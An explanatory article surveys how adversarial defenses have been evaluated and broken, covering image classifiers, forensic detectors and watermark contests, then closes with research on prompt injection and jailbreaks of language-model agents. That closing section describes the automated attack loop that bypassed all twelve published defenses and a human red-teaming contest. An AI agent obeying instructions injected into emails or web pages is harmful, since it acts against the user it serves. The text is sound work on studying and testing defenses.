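| Attack the whole defense, or something close to it | ME-Net deletes random pixels, and an attack has to average over all of that randomness |
| Find the parts that matter | One defense took an exponential and then its logarithm, which changes nothing but makes the gradient unstable; removing this step broke it |
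| Change the goal if that makes the attack easier | To pass a statistical test, the auditors imitated the scores of an ordinary image |
| Make sure that a higher loss means a better attack | One attack could raise every detector's score equally without changing the prediction |
| Try different search methods | The designers of a network with a jagged response had not tried the black-box attacks that query the model directly |
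| Use a strong attack in adversarial training | The same network gained almost nothing from adversarial training, because the attack used in training was too weak |

The evaluation of the statistical test is a good example of reusing an existing attack. The test adds random noise to an image and rejects it if the network's scores shift in an unusual way. It detects images made with PGD because the network is too confident about them. It also detects images made by attacks that look for the smallest possible change, because these lie so close to the boundary between two classes that noise pushes them back across it. The designers knew that their defense was random, so they attacked it with PGD combined with EOT, the standard method for attacking randomized defenses. This made the images resistant to noise, but the network was still too confident about them. The auditors instead picked an ordinary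 image from another class and altered the attacked image until its scores matched those of the ordinary one. This cut detection to 17% and 10% in the two versions of the test, and adding EOT cut it to zero.

The network with the jagged response, *k*-Winners-Take-All, was designed to disrupt the gradient. Each layer keeps only the largest values and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image can alter which values survive, so the loss is flat over very short distances and then jumps, and the gradient describes only the flat piece around the current image. Its designers had tested it with gradient-based attacks of 20 to 40 steps and with attacks made on a separately trained copy, which they considered the strongest black-box test. The auditors averaged the gradient over 20,000 random points around the image at each step. This smoothed out the jumps enough for the attack to succeed almost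 every time.

Tramèr and colleagues expressed the general difficulty as an informal theorem: for any proposed attack, someone can build a weak defense that prevents it. If designers copy earlier adaptive attacks, those attacks become another static test. Tramèr and colleagues asked the community not to use the attacks in their paper as templates.

### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Others drew the opposite lesson from the same failures. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, observed that even papers whose authors tried to follow the 2019 guidelines could get their evaluations wrong. They blamed the lack of a test that works without adjustment for each new defense, and built one called AutoAttack. It runs four attacks in turn:

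- The first is a version of PGD that chooses its own step size. It starts with large steps and checks at intervals whether the loss is still rising. If fewer than three quarters of the recent steps have raised the loss, or if the best result has stopped improving, it halves the step size and restarts from the best image so far.
- The second is the same algorithm with a different loss, aimed in turn at each of the nine most likely wrong classes.
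- The third, FAB, looks for the smallest change that causes an error.
- The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients. It makes random changes, up to 5,000 per image, and keeps those that help.

An image counts as broken if any of the four succeeds, which is how the guidelines recommend scoring.

The new loss deals with the weakness behind defensive distillation, the 2015 defense whose apparent success came from very large scores. It uses the network's scores before the network turns them into probabilities. Write *c* for the score of the correct class, *r* for the highest score of any wrong class, and *s*₁ and *s*₃ for the highest and third-highest scores overall. The basic form of the loss, before any aiming at a particular class, is

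$$L = -\frac{c - r}{s_1 - s_3}$$

The numerator measures how far the correct class is ahead of its nearest rival, and the denominator removes the effect of scale. If the scores are 10 for the correct class, 8 for the next and 5 for the third, the network gives the correct class a probability of about 88%, which leaves the attacker a usable gradient. If all the scores are multiplied by 100, the probability is so close to 1 that the computer rounds it to exactly 1, and the gradient of the usual loss disappears. The new loss is −(10 − 8)/(10 − 5) = −0.4 with the original scores and −(1000 − 800)/(1000 − 500) = −0.4 with the larger ones, so scaling up the scores doesn't change it.

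Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 models from 35 papers. Among the 49 models without randomness, it found lower accuracy than the designers had reported in every case but one, where it came within 0.03 percentage points. Accuracy dropped by more than ten points for roughly a quarter of them, and one defense for handwritten digits went from 64% to zero. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model of Mądry and colleagues fell from 47% to 44%, but it overtook several newer defenses whose designers had claimed to beat it. Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack as a minimal test for any new defense, and did not claim it was the best possible attack.

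Later that year, it became the standard test for *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard of defended image classifiers. The leaderboard sets fixed limits on the attacker, such as a change of at most 8/255 per pixel value for CIFAR-10. A revised version of the paper reported more than 120 evaluations, and the best entries were still variants of adversarial training. *VanillaBench* (2026) describes RobustBench as the most widely used standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness.

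RobustBench excludes classifiers whose gradient is generally zero, those that use randomness, and those that run an optimization loop before answering. These categories are close to the three forms of obfuscated gradients. Croce and colleagues explain that such defenses mostly make attacks harder to run without making the model much more robust, and that no standard test for them is reliable. They restricted entries to keep the ranking trustworthy, and promised to relax the rules if better tests appeared. As a result, the leaderboard is least informative about these defenses, which have misled people more than any other kind.

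The jagged network shows how far off an automatic test can be even when a network satisfies the rules. Its designers had reported 52.4% accuracy under attack for the model tested, but AutoAttack found 18.5%. The best of AutoAttack's gradient-based attacks lowered accuracy to about 32% on its own, and Square Attack lowered it by more than ten points beyond what the gradient-based attacks had achieved together. Running Square Attack with 30 random restarts instead of one lowered accuracy to 7.4%. Croce and colleagues then added a warning that appears whenever Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points beyond the gradient-based attacks, which automates the second of the 2018 warning signs. They also invited outsiders to submit adaptive attacks, partly because designers might otherwise tailor their defenses to AutoAttack.

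### Can adaptive attacks be automated?

Tramèr and colleagues wrote that no automated tool, however sophisticated, can evaluate a defense comprehensively. They pointed out that AutoAttack had covered only four of the thirteen defenses they studied and had only partly succeeded against two that they had broken completely. It also could not directly handle defenses that detect and reject attacks.

The conference reviewers of Tramèr and colleagues were less sure. One worried that designers would go on neglecting strong adaptive attacks, by accident or on purpose, and asked whether the failures in the paper could be turned into automatic strategies. Another agreed with the claim in general but pointed out that PGD with better settings, which a tool could have found, had broken many of the thirteen defenses. This reviewer asked how many of them really needed a careful adaptive attack. Both reviewers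 later said the response had addressed most or all of their concerns about the comparison with AutoAttack. The second reviewer's question was still a good one, because the defenses differed. A program could have tried the more numerous and larger steps that were nearly enough against the group of networks trained to disagree, but breaking the statistical test required somebody to work out what the detector was measuring.

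A year later, Yao, Bielik and colleagues (2021), in *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses*, automated more of the work. They split known adaptive attacks into reusable parts: the search algorithm and its settings, the loss, and changes to the network such as deleting a layer or inserting a BPDA stand-in. Their program first looks for an altered copy of the network that is easier to attack. It then tries many combinations of algorithm and loss on a few images, keeps the best quarter, and tests those on more images. The program uses the altered copy only to produce candidates and checks each one on the real defense.

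This program found between 3% and 51% more adversarial examples than AutoAttack on ten of 24 defenses, and did about as well or slightly better on the others. Yao and colleagues said that they had automated only part of the process. They considered finding truly new attacks to be creative work that fully automated methods could not yet do.

So by 2021 the practical disagreement was fairly small. Programs could choose and tune known parts of attacks, but people still had to supply new ones. The claim that no tool could ever do the whole job was a prediction based on tools that recombined existing attacks. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025), by Carlini, Rando and colleagues, tested AI agents that read a paper and write their own attack code, so they are not limited to recombining existing attacks.

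### Testing the attack itself

If an attack fails, either the defense is strong or the attack is weak, and readers can't tell which from the accuracy figure alone. Two groups, both including Carlini, tried to find out which by examining the attack.

Pintor and colleagues looked for symptoms while the attack runs. They identified six ways in which a gradient-based attack can fail and gave each an automatic indicator:

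| What goes wrong | How the program notices | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| There is no usable gradient | The gradient is zero, or computing it causes an error | A smooth stand-in (BPDA) |
| The gradient is noisy | The loss varies by 10% or more on average among 100 points very close to the image | Averaging (EOT) |
| The attack code is faulty | The attack found an adversarial example on the way but returned a different image | Keep the best result |
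| The attack stops too early | The best loss is still improving in the last ten steps | More steps or a different step size |
| The attack leaves out part of the defense | The result fools a simplified copy but not the real defense | A new loss or copy, designed by hand |
| The attack gets stuck | It fails even with no limit on the change | A new loss, designed by hand |

The third row describes a previously undocumented bug. PGD can find an image that fools the model and then move on to one that doesn't. The versions in the four most used attack libraries, Foolbox, CleverHans, ART and Torchattacks, returned the last image even if it didn't fool the model. A designer who relied on one of these libraries could do everything else properly and still overestimate a defense's robustness.

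Pintor and colleagues then used the indicators to repair the original tests of seven defenses. Accuracy fell from 95% to 1% for defensive distillation, from 67% to 9% for a version of the jagged network, and from 32% to zero for a defense that transforms the input at random. The seven included a detector that one of the researchers, Angelo Sotgiu, had helped design, and its accuracy fell from 75% to 3%. An undefended model and an adversarially trained one, added as controls, triggered none of the indicators. The tests used only 100 images per model, but most of the drops are far too large for the small sample to matter.

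Pintor and colleagues also tested six newer defenses, most of them on RobustBench. AutoAttack's two versions of PGD set off the last indicator on all six, and the team concluded that the published accuracy figures were unreliable. But an unlimited attack sets off that indicator if it fails on even one of ten images, and for one model it failed on only two. The team also did not produce stronger attacks that lowered the published figures. Their results are a reason to test these defenses again, but they are much weaker evidence than a successful attack.

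In *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022) tested attacks more directly, by planting an adversarial example and checking whether the attack could find it. They compared a defense to a theorem and its evaluation to a proof. A mathematician can reject a proof by pointing to an error in one line, without showing that the theorem is false. Critics of a defense had to produce working adversarial examples, which is much more work, so Zimmermann and colleagues wanted a way to reject an evaluation without having to break the defense.

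For each test image, the procedure is as follows:

1. Keep the whole network except its last layer, so that whatever made the defense hard to attack is still there.
2. Make two sets of altered images, one with small random changes and one with changes exactly at the limit ε.
3. Train a new last layer to tell the two sets apart, and skip the image if it can't do so perfectly.
4. Run the designers' original attack on the new model, starting from the unaltered image.

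The new model puts the original image in one class and the images at the limit in the other, so each image at the limit is an adversarial example that the attack is allowed to reach. An attack passes if it succeeds on at least 95% of the test images. The researchers also try random guessing, because if guessing can pass the test, passing it doesn't show that an attack works. For defenses with a detector, they add a reversed version in which the attack has to find an image that the detector rejects. An attack that ignores the detector will usually fail one of the two versions.

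They applied this test to thirteen published defenses, some of them also in the 2020 audit, and the original attacks failed it for eleven. Nobody had yet broken two of those eleven defenses. For one of the two, the original attack found the planted examples only 4% of the time, which the researchers traced to a coding error that let part of the network change during the attack. Fixing the error and running the attack for 75 steps instead of 20 reduced the defense's accuracy from 60% to 1% or less. For the other, the designers had attacked only the classifier and not its detector. Attacking both reduced robust accuracy from 99% to under 12%.

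All thirteen original evaluations turned out to be wrong, so the experiment measures how often the test catches a bad evaluation, but not how often it would reject a good one. The stronger attacks that broke the defenses give some indication of that rate, since four of them also failed the test. Zimmermann and colleagues take these failures to mean that still better attacks exist. But a test can also be too hard, so they recommend starting with a difficult version and easing it until the attack passes, then checking that random guessing does much worse.

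Two faulty evaluations passed the planted test. For one, the test was too easy, since random guessing succeeded more than 75% of the time. In the other, the attack worked, but the designers had set it to move each image away from the class the model predicted rather than the correct class. When the model was already wrong, the attack sometimes corrected the mistake, which raised the measured accuracy. The test could not reveal this error because the new model always classifies the original image correctly.

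## What happened in image forensics, watermarking and hidden messages?

The audits of 2016 to 2020 mostly dealt with classifiers of digits, animals and other laboratory images, which few people outside research had any reason to fool. Forensic detectors, which judge whether an image or recording is genuine, altered or synthetic, are an obvious target for forgers. Researchers in forensics, watermarking and hidden messages were attacking each other's methods, and sometimes their own, well before Carlini and Farid wrote their joint paper.

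### Carlini and Farid's attacks on fake-image detectors

Carlini and Farid begin with a 17-year-old who, as a prank, invented a candidate for the US Congress named Andrew Walz, gave him a computer-generated portrait and got Twitter to verify his account. A leading detector rated the portrait 87% fake. After a change too small to see, the detector rated it 99% real.

Sheng-Yu Wang and four colleagues had built that detector. They trained it on 720,000 images, half real and half from a single image generator, and it recognized fakes from ten other generators. It also worked on blurred and compressed images. The second detector in the study, by Joel Frank and colleagues, relies on regular patterns that generators leave when they enlarge an image. Farid was therefore testing detectors built by others in his field.

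Both detectors give each image a score *f*, which is higher the more likely the image is to be fake. Carlini and Farid measured the first detector's performance mainly by its AUC, the area under a curve that plots the share of fakes caught against the share of real images wrongly flagged, for every possible cutoff. The AUC equals the chance that the detector ranks a random fake above a random real image:

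$$\text{AUC} = \Pr\left[f(x_{\text{fake}}) > f(x_{\text{real}})\right]$$

Suppose three fakes score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and three real photographs score 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. The fake has the higher score in eight of the nine possible pairs of a fake and a real photograph, so the AUC is 0.89. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5. If an attacker lowers the fakes' scores to 0.15, 0.05 and 0.03, the fake scores higher in only one pair and the AUC drops to 0.11.

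Wang's detector had an AUC of about 0.95 or better before the attacks.

| What the attacker changes | Access to the detector | AUC after the attack |
|---|---|---|
| The lowest bit of each pixel | Full | 0.0005 |
| A patch covering 1% of the image | Full | 0.08 |
| One setting inside the image generator | Full | 0.17 |
| The lowest bits, worked out on a different detector | None | 0.22 |

Carlini and Farid first looked for the smallest change δ that would make a fake pass as real, by minimizing

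$$\|\delta\|_2 + c\, f(x+\delta)$$

The first term is the size of the change, the second is the fakeness score, and *c* sets the balance between them. The resulting changes were so small that they disappeared when the researchers saved the picture, because an ordinary image file rounds every value to one of 256 levels. The researchers therefore let each value move by at most one level, and repeatedly restored the least altered pixels to see how few they needed to change. Changing 1% of the pixels was enough to make half of the fakes look real, and 4% was enough for about 90%. Making half of the real photographs look fake took just under 7% of the pixels.

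These attacks require a separate calculation for every image. The attacker computes the patch, a visible square of noise 24 pixels on each side, only once and can then paste it onto any fake. The generator attack changes an input to the image generator, StyleGAN, instead of the finished picture. StyleGAN takes one input for broad features such as pose and another for details such as freckles. Carlini and Farid searched for a single value of the second input that made the faces pass as real, whatever the first input was. The faces looked just as realistic as before.

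To attack Wang's detector without access to it, they trained their own, with a smaller network and a simpler procedure. Theirs was clearly worse, with an AUC of 0.85, but images that fooled it usually fooled Wang's too. This is the weakest result in the table and the most worrying, since a social network would probably keep its detector private.

An AUC of 0.0005 is worse than guessing, because the detector rates the real photograph as more suspicious than the altered fake in 1,999 of 2,000 pairs. No cutoff can catch more than a few of these fakes without also rejecting nearly every real picture. Reversing the detector's verdicts would help only if every forger had used the attack, because ordinary fakes still get high scores and a reversed detector would let them all through. Carlini and Farid add that such a detector may do more harm than having none, because a fake that passes the check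 looks more credible.

Wang's detector was also unusually fragile. An ordinary image classifier with the same architecture tolerated changes more than 16 times larger. When the researchers averaged the changes that fooled the detector, they saw a grid of 8-by-8-pixel blocks, the size JPEG compression uses. They suspected, but had not confirmed, that some trace of compression in the training images was responsible. If so, the detector had partly learned to recognize how images were stored, as well as how they were generated.

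The evidence is limited because most of the attacks were on one detector. Frank's detector faced only a version of the lowest-bit attack, and the share of fakes it caught fell from 99% to zero. Both detectors also lacked any protection against adversarial examples, so their failure is roughly what one would expect from the audits of image classifiers. Carlini and Farid recommended trying adversarial training and randomized smoothing on forensic detectors, though they doubted that adversarial training alone would help much.

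A real forger might not need any of these techniques. If a detector catches 90% of fakes, someone who uploads different portraits until one passes will need ten on average. Carlini and Farid still thought such detectors were worth having, because they would at least have made things harder for the 17-year-old.

### Counter-forensics and the replies to it

Forensics researchers had long called this kind of work counter-forensics. In *Counter-Forensics*, Böhme and Kirchner (2012) compare its relation to forensics with that of code-breaking to cryptography. In 2007, they had presented a paper on hiding the signs of tampering, years before adversarial examples became a subject in deep learning.

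Their definition resembles the one for adversarial examples. A forensic algorithm is vulnerable if an attacker can turn an image *I* into an image *J* such that

$$\text{decide}(J) \neq \text{decide}(I)$$

while *J* still shows the same scene, and if finding *J* takes a realistic amount of computing. There is no ε. The attacker may change as many pixels as they like provided the meaning survives, which is closer to the broad definition that Gilmer and colleagues later asked for.

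Böhme and Kirchner also explain why investigators can't simply keep their methods secret. Evidence that leads to a conviction in open court has to withstand examination by independent experts, who would then learn the technique. They add that attacks are worth studying for more than testing detectors, because forensic methods can link a photograph to a particular camera and whistle-blowers may need a way to remove that link.

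That link comes from faint noise that is specific to each camera's sensor. A forger can add another camera's noise to a picture, but the original noise remains, and Böhme and Kirchner point out that a thorough investigator may notice both. In 2010, a team including Jessica Fridrich, a specialist in identifying cameras this way, published "Countering counter-forensics" in reply to such forgeries.

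The longest exchange was about JPEG compression. JPEG divides a picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, describes each block with 64 frequency coefficients, and rounds every coefficient to a multiple of some step. With a step of 10, both 7.8 and 13.2 become 10. An investigator who counts the coefficients finds many at 0, 10 and 20 and none in between. These gaps show that somebody has compressed the picture before, and a region with a different pattern may have come from another photograph.

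In 2010 Matthew Stamm, K. J. Ray Liu and two colleagues worked out how to hide the gaps that compression leaves in the counts of a picture's coefficients. They added random noise to the coefficients so that the counts looked like those of a picture that had never been compressed. The noise can imitate the overall distribution of the lost values, but it can't restore the values themselves.

Forensics researchers soon found ways to detect the noise. *Revealing the Traces of JPEG Compression Anti-Forensics* showed how an investigator could still tell that a picture had been compressed, whatever rounding steps the original file had used. Li, Luo and Huang (2012) proposed another countermeasure in *Countering anti-JPEG compression forensics*. By then some researchers were working on both hiding compression and detecting it. One group built a detector for the noise, improved the noise until that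 detector missed it, and then detected the improved version with a technique from the search for hidden messages. *Improving JPEG Image Anti-forensics* likewise contains both a new test for earlier compression and a better way to hide it.

Forensics researchers were doing this kind of adaptive testing before most designers of defenses against adversarial examples were. It doesn't seem to have produced detectors that withstand attacks in general. According to the survey *Recent Advances in Digital Image and Video Forensics, Anti-forensics and Counter Anti-forensics* (2024), most attacks target one particular technique and most countermeasures address one particular attack. Far fewer researchers had studied attacks on video forensics than on image forensics.

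Machine learning changed the tools of both attackers and defenders. *A Counter-Forensic Method for CNN-Based Camera Model Identification* (2018) attacks neural networks that identify which camera model took a picture, and cites both the forensic exchanges and the early papers on adversarial examples. *Diffusion models meet image counter-forensics* (2023) applies diffusion models, the technology behind many image generators, to counter-forensics. It distinguishes attacks on a single forensic trace from general attacks, which try to erase every trace of forgery and so should deceive any detector, even if the forger doesn't know which one will be used.

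### The SDMI challenge

A watermark is a signal hidden in a recording or picture that software can read but people don't notice. In September 2000 the Secure Digital Music Initiative (SDMI), a consortium of music-industry companies, invited the public to break six technologies for protecting music, four of them watermarks. The challenge ran for about three weeks and attracted more than 400 entries, according to InternetNews' *Princeton Team Cracks SDMI*.

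For each watermark, entrants received a song without the mark, the same song with it, and a different song with a mark. They had to make the mark in this last song undetectable without changing how it sounded. They could use an online checker to see whether they had succeeded. SDMI did not explain how any of the marks worked.

Craver, McGregor and colleagues, in *Reading Between the Lines*, describe how a team from Princeton, Rice University and Xerox's research center, led by the Princeton professor Edward Felten, defeated all four:

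- They measured how one mark had altered each short stretch of the first song, then reversed the same alteration in the second. Further analysis showed that this mark used faint echoes with changing delays, and a patent search turned up what looked like the same scheme.
- Another mark left narrow gaps in the sound's frequencies, near 2,800 and 3,500 hertz. The team filled them with random values.
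- A third consisted of short bursts around 1,350 hertz. Shifting the pitch by about a quarter tone removed it, and so did filtering out that frequency.
- They defeated the last by slightly stretching and squeezing the music in time, by no more than about 0.6 milliseconds.

SDMI's checker accepted all of these attacks. The team noted that real pirates would have had more time and information than the challenge provided, so it tested the watermarks less severely than actual use would have.

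SDMI offered successful entrants a small cash payment only if they signed a confidentiality agreement. Felten's team gave up the money to keep the right to publish, and a workshop on information hiding accepted their paper in February 2001. On 31 March, Felten sent it to the head of Verance, a company whose watermark was already in commercial use. The 31 March date comes from *Frequently Asked Questions about Felten & USENIX v. RIAA Legal Case* by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group that represented the researchers.

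Verance threatened legal action within a week, and the Recording Industry Association of America (RIAA) followed on 9 April. Oppenheim (2001), in *RIAA/SDMI Legal Threat Letter (April 9, 2001)*, accepted that the researchers wanted to keep SDMI from adopting a flawed system, but argued that the terms of the challenge allowed attacks only on the sample files. He wrote that publication would help people attack real music and could expose the team to action under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a 1998 law against getting around copy protection. He urged them to withdraw the paper and have the workshop's copies destroyed. The letter also went to the program chair, officials at Princeton and the commander of the Naval Research Laboratory, where the chair worked.

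The researchers, however, believed that SDMI had given explicit permission to study its technologies and that only people who wanted the prize had to promise secrecy, according to *The ACM Declaration in Felten v. RIAA* in Communications of the ACM. They nevertheless withdrew the paper on 26 April, the day they were due to present it. In June they asked a federal court to declare publication lawful. The RIAA and SDMI then said they did not intend to sue, and the team presented the paper in August at a conference of USENIX, a computing association that had joined the case.

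No court decided who was right. A federal judge dismissed the case in November 2001 after less than 25 minutes of argument, according to EFF's *Judge Denies Scientists' Free Speech Rights* (2001), and the researchers chose not to appeal. EFF's *Security Researchers Drop Scientific Censorship Case* (2002) quotes the RIAA as saying that it had felt Felten should publish his findings, which is hard to reconcile with a letter asking for the paper to be destroyed. In its invitation, SDMI had told people how to attack but left it open to dispute whether they could publish, and Felten's team needed months and a lawsuit before they could present their results.

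### BOWS and BOSS

Academic watermarking researchers ran their own contest five years later, and they planned for publication. In December 2005, ECRYPT, a European research network, put three watermarked grayscale pictures online for a contest called Break Our Watermarking System, or BOWS. Participants uploaded altered copies to a server, which reported whether it could still detect the mark and how much the picture had changed. To enter the Hall of Fame, they had to remove the mark from all three pictures and briefly explain how.

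The organizers measured picture quality by the peak signal-to-noise ratio, or PSNR, in decibels:

$$\text{PSNR} = 10 \log_{10} \frac{255^2}{\text{MSE}}$$

MSE is the average squared difference between the old and new pixel values, which run from 0 to 255. PSNR is higher when the changes are smaller. Changing every pixel by 8 gives an MSE of 64 and a PSNR of about 30 dB, the lowest PSNR the rules allowed.

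The method of watermarking was secret for the first three months. The organizers then revealed it and kept the contest open for three more, to find out how much this knowledge helped. In ECRYPT's *Proceedings of the 2nd WAVILA Challenge (2nd WaCha)* (2007), Mauro Barni and A. Piva, who analyzed the contest, give the results:

| | Method secret | Method public |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures uploaded | 72,074 | 721,734 |
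| Uploads that removed the mark within the quality limit | 10,034 (13.9%) | 20,666 (2.9%) |
| Participants who defeated all three pictures | 10 | 17 |
| Best average quality | 39.22 dB | 58.07 dB |

A team led by Scott Craver, who had also worked on the SDMI paper, won the first phase. Craver, Atakli and Yu (2007) explain in *Reverse-Engineering a Watermark Detector Using an Oracle* that they worked out most of the secret method before attacking it. They uploaded pictures damaged so severely that only one type of watermark could have survived. The server still found the mark in one nearly unrecognizable picture, which indicated that the method worked on blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, as JPEG does. They then found that strongly amplifying four frequency coefficients in the first picture made the mark unreadable. Working out the method took dozens of queries, far fewer than automated techniques needed.

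The winning score of the second phase came from Andreas Westfeld of the Technical University of Dresden. Westfeld (2006), in *Lessons from the BOWS Contest*, describes the sensitivity attack he used, which resembles black-box attacks that use only a classifier's final answer:

1. Damage the marked picture until the detector can only just find the mark.
2. Change one frequency coefficient at a time, query the detector, and note which changes make the mark disappear.
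3. Return to the undamaged picture and apply the useful changes together, as weakly as possible.

Westfeld removed the marks with about 100,000 queries per picture, leaving roughly 95% of the pixels untouched and changing none by more than 4. Such an attack was impractical at first because the server allowed only a few dozen uploads a day. The organizers raised the limit to 5,000 after participants had defeated only one of the pictures. Barni (2007), in *Design and Analysis of the First BOWS Contest*, calls the sensitivity attack the most successful of the contest.

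The best score rose from 39 to 58 dB after the method was published, but Westfeld, who achieved it, made little use of the published details, and a group at the University of Vigo got a comparable result without them. The next-best score in the second phase was 36.76 dB, lower than Craver's in the first. The phases also weren't a controlled comparison, since the second had no prize and fewer participants. Craver's team had already inferred much of the secret, so the first phase didn't test a method that attackers knew nothing about. Barni and Piva concluded that knowing the method surely helps, but that it is hard to say how much. In this contest, attackers seem to have gained more from querying the detector thousands of times.

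The contest also showed that its quality score, PSNR, did not always match how good a picture looked. Westfeld shifted one picture sideways by a single pixel, which is barely noticeable, and its score fell below 20 dB. Another picture had obvious distortions in the sky and still scored above 30 dB. Attackers therefore did best with attacks that suited the formula, which were not always the ones that best preserved the picture.

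Break Our Steganographic System, or BOSS, was a similar contest for steganography, which means hiding messages in ordinary-looking files. In 2010 the designers of a steganographic method called HUGO published it and challenged others to detect it. Contestants received 1,000 pictures and had to decide which contained a hidden message. The winners, a team led by Fridrich, were right about 80% of the time, compared with about half for guessing. This left considerable doubt about any one picture, but someone who used HUGO regularly could no longer count on going unnoticed.

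In *Breaking HUGO*, Fridrich, Kodovský and colleagues (2011) described their attack in chronological order and aimed to reveal every detail. Nine years later, Tramèr and colleagues wrote up their thirteen attacks in much the same way.

### Watermarks for AI-generated images

Some companies now watermark the pictures their generators produce so that others can recognize them. This avoids having to find traces that a generator leaves by accident, but an attacker can try to remove the watermark or add it to pictures the generator didn't produce.

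Researchers at the University of Maryland organized a watermark-removal contest, Erasing the Invisible, at NeurIPS 2024. TRAILS's *UMD Researchers Organize NeurIPS Competition to Improve AI Watermarks* reports that Trufo, a watermarking startup, helped provide $7,000 in prizes. As in BOWS, one track kept the watermarking methods secret and the other named them. But contestants now had to handle many watermarks at once, and the organizers used more than a single formula to judge quality, with people checking the final rankings.

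In total, 298 teams took part. On average, the top five teams in both tracks removed the marks from at least 89% of the images while keeping image quality high, according to *A Technical Report on “Erasing the Invisible”*. Keeping the watermarking method secret again gave little protection. In the secret track, the winners sorted the images by the faint traces the watermarks had left, much as Craver's team had inferred the BOWS method from the server's answers. They then passed each group through a diffusion model that redrew the pictures slightly, guided by captions from ChatGPT. Where they knew the method, they tailored the attack to it and corrected the colors afterward.

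These figures are for the best teams in a contest, not the average person who wants to pass off a fake. They are still a reason not to treat a missing watermark as evidence that a picture is real.

Adding a false watermark can do as much damage as removing a real one. HiddenLayer, a company that sells security for AI systems, examined the watermark on images from Titan, Amazon's image generator, and found that an attacker could remove it from Titan's images and add it to arbitrary ones. Amazon had set up a public service where anyone could check an image for the watermark. Someone who wanted to discredit a genuine news photograph could therefore have added the watermark to it, and Amazon's service would have identified the photograph as Titan's work.

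## Did the lessons carry over to language models?

At first, the lessons mostly didn't carry over to language models. By 2020 nearly every designer of an image defense tested it with some kind of adaptive attack, but people who built defenses for language models usually tested them against fixed collections of old attacks. In October 2025 Nasr and colleagues wrote that testing was now worse than it had been for adversarial examples a decade earlier. They attacked twelve published defenses. Most of the designers had reported attack success rates near zero, but Nasr and colleagues got past all twelve defenses, and past most of them more than 90% of the time.

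Attackers of language models usually attempt a jailbreak or a prompt injection. In a jailbreak, a user gets the model to do something its developer forbids, such as explaining how to make a weapon. In a prompt injection, someone other than the user hides instructions in material the model reads for the user, such as an email or a web page. Prompt injection is most dangerous for agents, which are language models that can act through tools such as a mail program or a bank account. For example, an agent summarizing an inbox may read an email containing instructions to forward everything to a stranger. The user's request and the email both reach the model as text, and models don't reliably distinguish commands from data.

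The attack success rate is the share of attempts, or of targeted tasks, in which the attacker gets the intended result.

### "The Attacker Moves Second"

*The Attacker Moves Second*, by Nasr and thirteen colleagues, appeared at the USENIX Security conference in 2026. According to the conference's listing, the fourteen included staff of three competing developers, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Carlini had moved from Google to Anthropic. Two of the fourteen had designed defenses that the paper broke. Chawin Sitawarin was one of four designers of StruQ, and Sander Schulhoff had written up Prompt Sandwiching. Their involvement makes it a joint paper, although the teams behind most of the other defenses took no part.

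All of the attacks follow the same loop:

1. Propose some candidate texts.
2. Score each one by how the defended model responds.
3. Select the most promising.
4. Use them to improve the next proposals.

The team ran this loop in four ways. The first used gradients, as PGD does, but words can't change by small amounts the way pixels can. The researchers found these attacks unreliable and used them on only one defense. In the second, a language model proposed an attack, received the response and its score, and tried again, for five rounds per session and 32 sessions per test case. The team then trained the attacking model to favor what had worked. In the third, a language model rewrote earlier attempts, eight at a time, for up to 800 queries. Another model graded each failed attempt from 1 to 10 to guide the next ones. The fourth was a contest for human attackers.

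The table gives the best result of the automated attacks. If the team combined a defense with several language models, the figure is for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, except for MELON, where it is for Llama 3.3 70B.

| Family | Defense | How it works | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Spotlighting | Marks off outside text with special delimiters | 99% |
| Prompting | Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the outside text | 95% |
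| Prompting | RPO | Adds a prompt optimized to prevent jailbreaks | 98% |
| Training | Circuit Breakers | Trains the model to resist jailbreaks | 100% |
| Training | StruQ | Trains the model to obey only the user's part of the input | 100% |
| Training | MetaSecAlign | Trains the model to prefer the user's instructions | 96% |
| Filtering | Protect AI | Classifies text as safe or unsafe | 90% |
| Filtering | PromptGuard | The same | 94% |
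| Filtering | PIGuard | The same | 71% |
| Filtering | Model Armor | The same (a Google product) | 90% |
| Secret knowledge | Data Sentinel | Checks whether the text distracts a model from repeating a secret key | Bypassed every time |
| Secret knowledge | MELON | Runs the agent a second time on a dummy request and compares its actions | 95% |

The rates show that each defense fails against a determined attacker, and the reasons differ by family. The rates can't be used to rank the defenses, because the team followed each defense's own test procedure where it could.

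The prompting defenses remind the model what the user asked for. Many successful injections presented the malicious action as a step the model had to complete before the user's task, so the reminder didn't help. The search needed a median of 13 queries to find its first success against Gemini without a defense, and 14 with Spotlighting.

The second group of defenses relied on training models with attacks collected or generated in advance. Unlike adversarial training with PGD, which generates new attacks at every step, this mainly teaches a model to resist the attacks in the set. MetaSecAlign's designers had reported a 2% success rate for the standard attacks on AgentDojo, a simulated office where agents handle tasks such as email and travel bookings, but the search raised it to 96%.

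The filters missed injections that read like ordinary workplace notes. A filter strict enough to catch these would also reject many harmless messages, and some of the filters already interfered with normal use. Gemini completed 74% of its ordinary AgentDojo tasks without a defense and 39% with PIGuard, the most resistant of the four.

MELON is based on the idea that if an agent takes the same action for the user's real request and for an unrelated dummy request, the action must come from the outside text. The search got past MELON 76% of the time without any information about the defense, because some injections happened to work only with the real request. An attacker who had read the MELON paper could write an injection that applied only to the real request, and succeeded 95% of the time.

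These rates also depend on the model behind the defense. With GPT-5 Mini, the search succeeded in 75% of cases without any defense and in 47% to 81% with one. Nasr and colleagues believe a larger budget would break these combinations too, but they didn't test this.

### The contest

More than 500 people entered the contest, which offered $20,000 in prizes. Each of its 40 challenges paired an ordinary AgentDojo task with a malicious one. Contestants wrote text that the agent would come across while working, and watched its reasoning and actions as it ran. Nobody told them whether a defense was in place. A successful attack earned 5,000 points minus the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) submitted, so shorter attacks scored higher.

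Contestants beat every challenge, although most individual submissions failed. They found 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting, 178 on Prompt Sandwiching and 69 on MELON.

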